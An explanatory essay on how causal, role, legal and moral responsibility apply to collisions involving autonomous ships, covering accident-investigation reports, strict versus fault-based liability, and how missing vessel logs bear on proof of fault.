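*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible" and applies them to an imagined accident. A remote operator sees that an uncrewed cargo ship is going to hit a crewed one, but the link fails before the operator can act. The uncrewed ship switches to autonomous mode. Heavy rain and salt on its poorly maintained cameras prevent its network from classifying the other ship in time, and several people die in the collision.

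| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Question about the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to cause the outcome | Did the poor maintenance contribute to the failed classification? |
| Role | Having a task or duty that comes with a job | Who had to keep the cameras clean? |
| Legal liability | In negligence, a breach of a duty of care that causes harm within the scope of that duty | Did the owner inspect and maintain the cameras adequately? |
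| Moral | Being a cause, having a real choice and being able to foresee the result | Could the owner have foreseen that dirty cameras might lead to a collision? |

Being a cause is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility but isn't enough for either. Porter and colleagues don't hold the remote operator morally responsible for failing to send an order, because the link was broken. The operator might still be responsible for failing to warn the other ship by some other means. Unlike a company, the ship's software can't be legally or morally responsible, so an investigator who finds an error in the software still has to look for the people responsible for it.

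Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest person can become a "liability sink", bearing the legal consequences of a much wider failure. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the car's safety driver but not Uber. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but the engineering failures went unpunished. To avoid this at sea, an investigator should check whether the operator's duties were clear, achievable and compatible. An operator who had to watch six vessels and answer every alert within ten seconds may have had an impossible job.

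Claimants may also choose the defendant whose fault is easiest to prove. In the imagined collision, a lawyer might pursue the companies that made, installed or maintained the cameras, because tracing the network's error to somebody's decision could be very complicated. A successful claim might therefore show little about which fault mattered most. Porter and colleagues' framework can help identify people a claim has missed, but it doesn't set their shares of the fault.

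### Safety reports and liability claims

Under the UK's *Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026*, in force since 15 May 2026, the sole objective of a MAIB investigation is to prevent future accidents. MAIB does not set out to determine liability, and it may apportion blame only as far as that objective requires. Its reports cannot be used in liability cases unless the Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents or a court decides otherwise. MAIB included these rules in its interim report on *Iceni Legend* and X18.

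The English High Court upheld the same principle before those regulations. Lloyd's List's *Marine accident reports remain inadmissible in English courts* describes a challenge that followed the use of an air accident report in a civil case. Mr Justice Teare ruled that the harm to investigations would outweigh any benefit to the commercial dispute. Witnesses may well speak less freely if an opponent can quote the report in court.

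The drawback is that the parties may have to prove the cause again with their own experts, who could reach a different conclusion. The parties therefore need the vessel's logs as much as MAIB does.

Some safety bodies go further and avoid the word "cause". Porter and colleagues cite NHS England, which advises its investigators not to use the word because it is associated with blame. They argue that this worry can be excessive, since causing an accident is only one condition of being liable for it. An investigator who avoids naming causes also makes the next accident harder to prevent.

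### Fault-based or strict liability

Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) explains that the MASS Code doesn't allocate liability, which is left to existing law. The law firm expects that claims could reach remote operations centres and software developers as well as shipowners. In Ocean Oculus' *Autonomous vessel accountability*, Neil Salter of a professional body for marine engineers suggests that insurers might also try to recover their payments from the people who wrote the algorithms.

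Collision claims have depended on fault for centuries. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, argues that strict liability may suit ships that navigate themselves. Under strict liability, the owner pays for the harm even after taking reasonable care. Carey sets out five reasons that the legal scholar Barış Soyer gives for this:

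1. Sharing out fault for complex software would take a long time and cost a lot.
2. A court may struggle to find fault in a decision that reflects the designer's ethical values.
3. Software that keeps learning may behave in ways its designer never intended.
4. The public may accept unfamiliar ships more readily if compensation is certain.
5. Courts already shape the law of civil wrongs to fit policy and social needs.

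The cost argument is strong because a motor boat's owner can hardly afford to replay dozens of combinations of faults on somebody else's software. The argument from self-learning is weaker for a vessel whose network stays fixed after training. An investigator can replay a ship's decision with a different label or weight, and can sometimes find the cause without any explanation from the ship. This weakens Carey's comparison of an autonomous ship to a dog that can't explain why it bit someone. Fault can also be plain without any analysis of a network, as on VICAR 602, where somebody disabled collision avoidance and the crew was distracted.

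Carey also points out that accident statistics count collisions that people cause but not those that a crew on board prevents. Nobody can yet say with confidence that autonomous ships are safer, and she thinks the people who benefit from them should bear the risk in the meantime.

One objection to strict liability comes from the maritime lawyer Nicholas Healy. Suppose a fishing boat is 20 per cent at fault for a collision with a supertanker. The tanker suffers £10 million of damage and the fishing boat £200,000. If the owners pay according to fault, the fishing boat's owner owes £2 million and the tanker's owner owes £160,000. If each is strictly liable to the other, the fishing boat's owner owes £10 million and the tanker's owner owes £200,000. Carey proposes strict liability for autonomous ships, so the owner of a crewed fishing boat wouldn't face that bill under her scheme, but the owner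 of an autonomous ship that collided with a much more valuable autonomous ship could.

Another objection, which Carey takes from Felix Collin's work, is that the owner of an autonomous vessel might have to pay for a collision that a crew on board couldn't have prevented. With a crewed ship, the same accident might involve no fault. This is unfair to the owner, but if the owner doesn't pay, the equally blameless owner of the other boat may have to bear the loss.

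Carey would send claims to the shipowner and let the owner limit the total, as maritime law already allows. She thinks a direct product claim against the software designer could get round those limits and make insurance unaffordable. The shipowner could instead recover money from the supplier under their contract. A supplier protected from claims has less reason to be careful, a weakness Carey partly acknowledges. It would have even less reason if the shipowner agreed by contract not to claim against it.

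Her model is the international regime for passenger ships. After a shipping incident, a carrier is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a limit, and above that limit it is liable unless it proves it wasn't at fault. It can escape strict liability if the incident was caused wholly by a third party who intended to cause it. That exception would be narrow for spoofing. It wouldn't cover a signal aimed at a different target, or a false AIS report that caused harm partly because the vessel's tracker never rechecked it.

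### When the evidence cannot decide

When the cause of a collision remains in doubt, the damages are "borne by those who have suffered them" under Article 2 of the 1910 Collision Convention, as reprinted by Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide. The same rule applies to pure accidents. A Belgian parliamentary paper published by La Chambre notes that some countries' earlier laws divided the loss in half in cases of doubt, while others divided it according to the value of the ships.

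Leaving the loss where it falls avoids blaming someone without proof, but in the invented collision it favours the vessel's owner and suppliers. A 60-metre vessel can destroy a six-metre boat and suffer little more than scratched paint. The boat's owner bears nearly all the loss but has little of the evidence, because the vessel's owner and suppliers hold nearly all of it. A company that keeps poor records could then be better off than one whose careful records prove its fault.

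Medieval sea law offers a precedent for counting silence against a party. Under the Laws of Wisby, when a ship under sail damaged another, her master and crew could swear that the damage was neither deliberate nor avoidable. If they swore, the loss was shared. If they refused, their ship paid for all of it. A missing log could similarly count against a company today, though a log may be lost by accident, whereas refusing the oath was a choice.

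Carey discusses a modern version, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm, and such accidents don't normally happen when people take proper care, a court can infer negligence unless the defendant explains what happened. Carey links this to the principle that a party should have to prove facts only it knows. This seems fairer than assuming fault after every collision, because a company with good logs can clear itself.

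How strongly a missing log counts as evidence of fault depends on why it is missing. Suppose companies at fault lose the relevant log in 30 per cent of cases and blameless ones in 10 per cent. If the probability of fault was 50 per cent before anyone looked for the log, its absence raises that to 75 per cent. But if the log is missing because the vessel sank and nobody could recover the recorder, blameless companies would have lost it as often as those at fault, so its absence does not change the probability of fault.

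The owner may still have been careless in keeping the only copy of the log on board. A court could penalise that to encourage better records, but it should recognise that the penalty enforces a duty to keep evidence and does not establish what caused the collision. The case for a penalty is strongest when a rule or contract required the log and the party that controlled it deleted it after learning of the accident. It is weaker when the log held candidate plans or confidence scores that nobody had required the vessel to store.

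The party that loses the record may not be the one facing the claim. If a supplier overwrites the planner's settings by remote update the morning after the collision, the boat's owner should still be able to rely on the missing record in a claim against the vessel's owner, who chose the supplier. The vessel's owner should then be able to rely on it in a claim against the supplier. Strict liability would help the boat's owner get paid without the record, but the vessel's owner might still need the record to recover the money from the supplier.
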